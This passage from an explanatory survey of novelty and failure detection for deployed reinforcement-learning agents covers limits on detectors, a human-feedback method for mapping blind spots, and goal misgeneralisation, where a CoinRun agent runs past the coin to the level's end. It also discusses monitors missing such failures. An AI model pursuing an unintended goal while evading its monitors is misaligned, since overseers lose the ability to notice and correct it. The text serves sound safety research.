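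A small example illustrates the difficulty, though not the proof. Suppose the robot has recorded 1,000 walks, none of them on carpet. Carpet might be a rare part of ordinary walks, turning up once in 5,000, in which case there is an 82% chance that 1,000 walks include none. Or carpet might never appear in ordinary walks, and the robot will meet it only after a move to another building. The records look the same in both cases, so the detector has to treat carpet the same way in both. It will therefore either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss a real change in the second. Thousands more walks could settle the question for carpet, but some rarer surface would always remain.

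Under the theorem, a detector can still be useful, but its success depends on an assumption about what novelty looks like, and familiar data cannot confirm that assumption. Each method in the earlier sections relies on such an assumption in its choice of distance, feature or class of models. Haider and colleagues recommend that engineers work out how unknown events might show up in a task before they design a detector, and they accept that the detector will then find only certain kinds of unknown events.

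### Mapping blind spots with human feedback

If the agent can't tell a safe situation from an unsafe one, a person who can may still mark where each occurs. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A car trained in it couldn't tell a road with an ambulance from one without, so it would confidently keep driving when it should pull over, and more training in the same simulator wouldn't help.

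They call a state s, as the agent perceives it, a blind spot if at least one real situation that looks like s makes the agent's usual action unacceptable. Their method finds such states in four steps:

1. A supervisor watches the agent in the real environment and corrects it, or demonstrates the task. Each visit to a state gets the label "acceptable" or "unacceptable".
2. A statistical procedure estimates how reliable the labels are and combines those for each state into one verdict.
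3. A classifier learns from these verdicts to predict the probability that any state, including one nobody has visited, is a blind spot.
4. When that probability exceeds a threshold, the agent asks the supervisor what to do.

If the supervisor directly judges the agent's action, one "unacceptable" label proves that a state is a blind spot, but "acceptable" labels can't rule that out, however many there are. For example, if an ambulance is present on one in 200 visits to a stretch of road, there is a 61% chance that 100 visits include none. Labels inferred from demonstrations can also be wrong because the agent's action may differ from the supervisor's when both are fine.

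Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple games. In Catcher, an agent that had learned to catch falling fruit met bad fruit that it should avoid but couldn't tell from good fruit. In a version of Flappy Bird, an agent that had learned to fly high should have flown low near copper pipes, but it couldn't tell copper from steel. The supervisor was a program that had learned the altered game. A strict supervisor accepted only the best action, while a lenient one objected only to serious mistakes. The table gives the reward in Flappy Bird and, in brackets, the share of steps on which the agent asked for help.

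| Source of feedback | Strict supervisor | Lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None, agent never asks | −319 (0%) | −316 (0%) |
| Corrections | −147 (21%) | −125 (14%) |
| Demonstrations | −198 (20%) | −186 (23%) |
| Demonstrations, with a review of the agent's choices | −151 (25%) | −373 (5%) |
| None, agent always asks | 13 (100%) | 13 (100%) |

An agent trained on corrections recovered more than half of the lost reward while getting help on about a fifth of its steps or fewer. An agent trained on demonstrations followed by a lenient review did worse than one that never asked for help. The demonstrator avoided the dangerous states, so the agent got no labels from them, and the reviewer approved the agent's choices in the states leading up to them. As a result, the agent flew high without asking for help.

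The quality of the map also depended on how the feedback was collected. In Catcher with a strict supervisor, the classifier's F1 score on unvisited states was 0.99 when the feedback came from randomly chosen states, but 0.46 when it came from corrections during play. Real supervisors would give feedback during a run, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, so the lower figure is more realistic.

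When two situations give the agent identical readings, the method has it ask for help in both, so some requests are unnecessary. Nobody has to foresee the ambulance, but one has to appear while a competent supervisor is watching. The classifier can also generalise only if blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. In Catcher, for example, bad fruit fell only in the right half of the screen. The classifier would miss a hazard that first appears after the supervisor has left, in a place that looks like everywhere else.

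### Capable behaviour towards the wrong goal

An agent can also fail by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles competently. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one its designers wanted.

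Suppose the walking robot's charging dock always stood at the top of a ramp in simulation, and the robot's owner later puts the dock beside the ramp. If the robot learned to climb ramps rather than to find the dock, it will walk past the dock and up the slope. Its posture is familiar, each step has the effect its model predicted, and several models trained on the same data would make similar predictions about the next step, so prediction error and disagreement may stay low throughout. A novelty score computed from images might rise because the dock has moved, but the dock is small, so moving it changes few pixels. These expectations are based on how the signals work, not on tests of detectors on such agents.

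The reward would reveal the failure, but Haider and colleagues note that it is usually unavailable after deployment. A monitor with an independent description of the task, such as Sentinel's progress check, has a better chance of detecting that the robot isn't charging, but this depends on whether the person who wrote the description included what turned out to matter.

### Catching only the novelties that matter

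These detectors arguably don't need to notice every change, because the policy will cope with many of them, as it did with the 1% changes in dynamics that the smallest-sampled-error detector missed in its first tests. Similarly, in OpenMIND's version of Minecraft, an axe reduces the effort of cutting wood, but making one takes more effort than it can save in a single game, so an agent that has only the recipe does best to ignore it. If harmful changes disturb the signals more than harmless ones do, most of the changes the detectors miss will be harmless.

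The robot-arm experiment gives this reply some support. The three changes that caused the most task failures (the larger box, the moving box and the sphere) all had AUROCs of 0.98 or more. The heavier box and the box near the edge caused the fewest failures and had AUROCs below 0.8. In OOD-RL-Bench, detection also improved as a given change became more severe. Changes that affect the robot more tend to affect its readings more, at least once the effects have begun.

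But the pattern held only across different kinds of change, not among episodes with the same kind. Alarms went off in every moving-box episode, so they did not show which episodes would end in an accident. The heavier box caused few task failures but 30 accidents, most of them without a timely warning. In the slippery-car experiment, the patch caused a crash, yet ensemble disagreement hardly changed. *Biased Dreams* found that disagreement fell as the error grew. Disagreement ranked errors well in the ANYmal D audit, but that audit covered only familiar walking.

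The reply also assumes that the detector can estimate what matters. It can base this estimate on labelled failures, the features that influence the policy, or a value function learned in simulation, but each of these is least reliable for a hazard that nobody represented.

Foreseeing a change does not guarantee detecting it either. People at Waymo had identified freeway construction as a difficulty before its cars drove into closed lanes. The reply is therefore strongest for changes that disturb the agent's readings early, in proportion to the harm, and while the fallback still works. A sudden, unfamiliar failure such as a breaking plank meets none of these conditions.
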